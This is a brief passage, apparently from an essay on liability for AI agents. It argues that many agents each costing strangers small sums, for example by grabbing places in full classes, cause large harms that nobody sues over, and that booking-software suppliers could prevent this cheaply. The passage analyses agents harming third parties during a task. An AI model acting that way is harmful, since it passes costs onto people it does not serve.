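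Small losses can add up without anyone claiming them. If 100,000 agents each cost a stranger $5, the total is $500,000, but no single victim would go to court for $5. Customers may not demand a remedy, since they may prefer an agent that gets them into a full class. A vendor could therefore lose customers by making its agent avoid harming others. In this case, the supplier of the booking software could probably have prevented the harm most cheaply, because the software only needed to check who owned each booking. Making such suppliers liable would protect their customers from people with or without agents, but it would not stop an agent from trying other websites.
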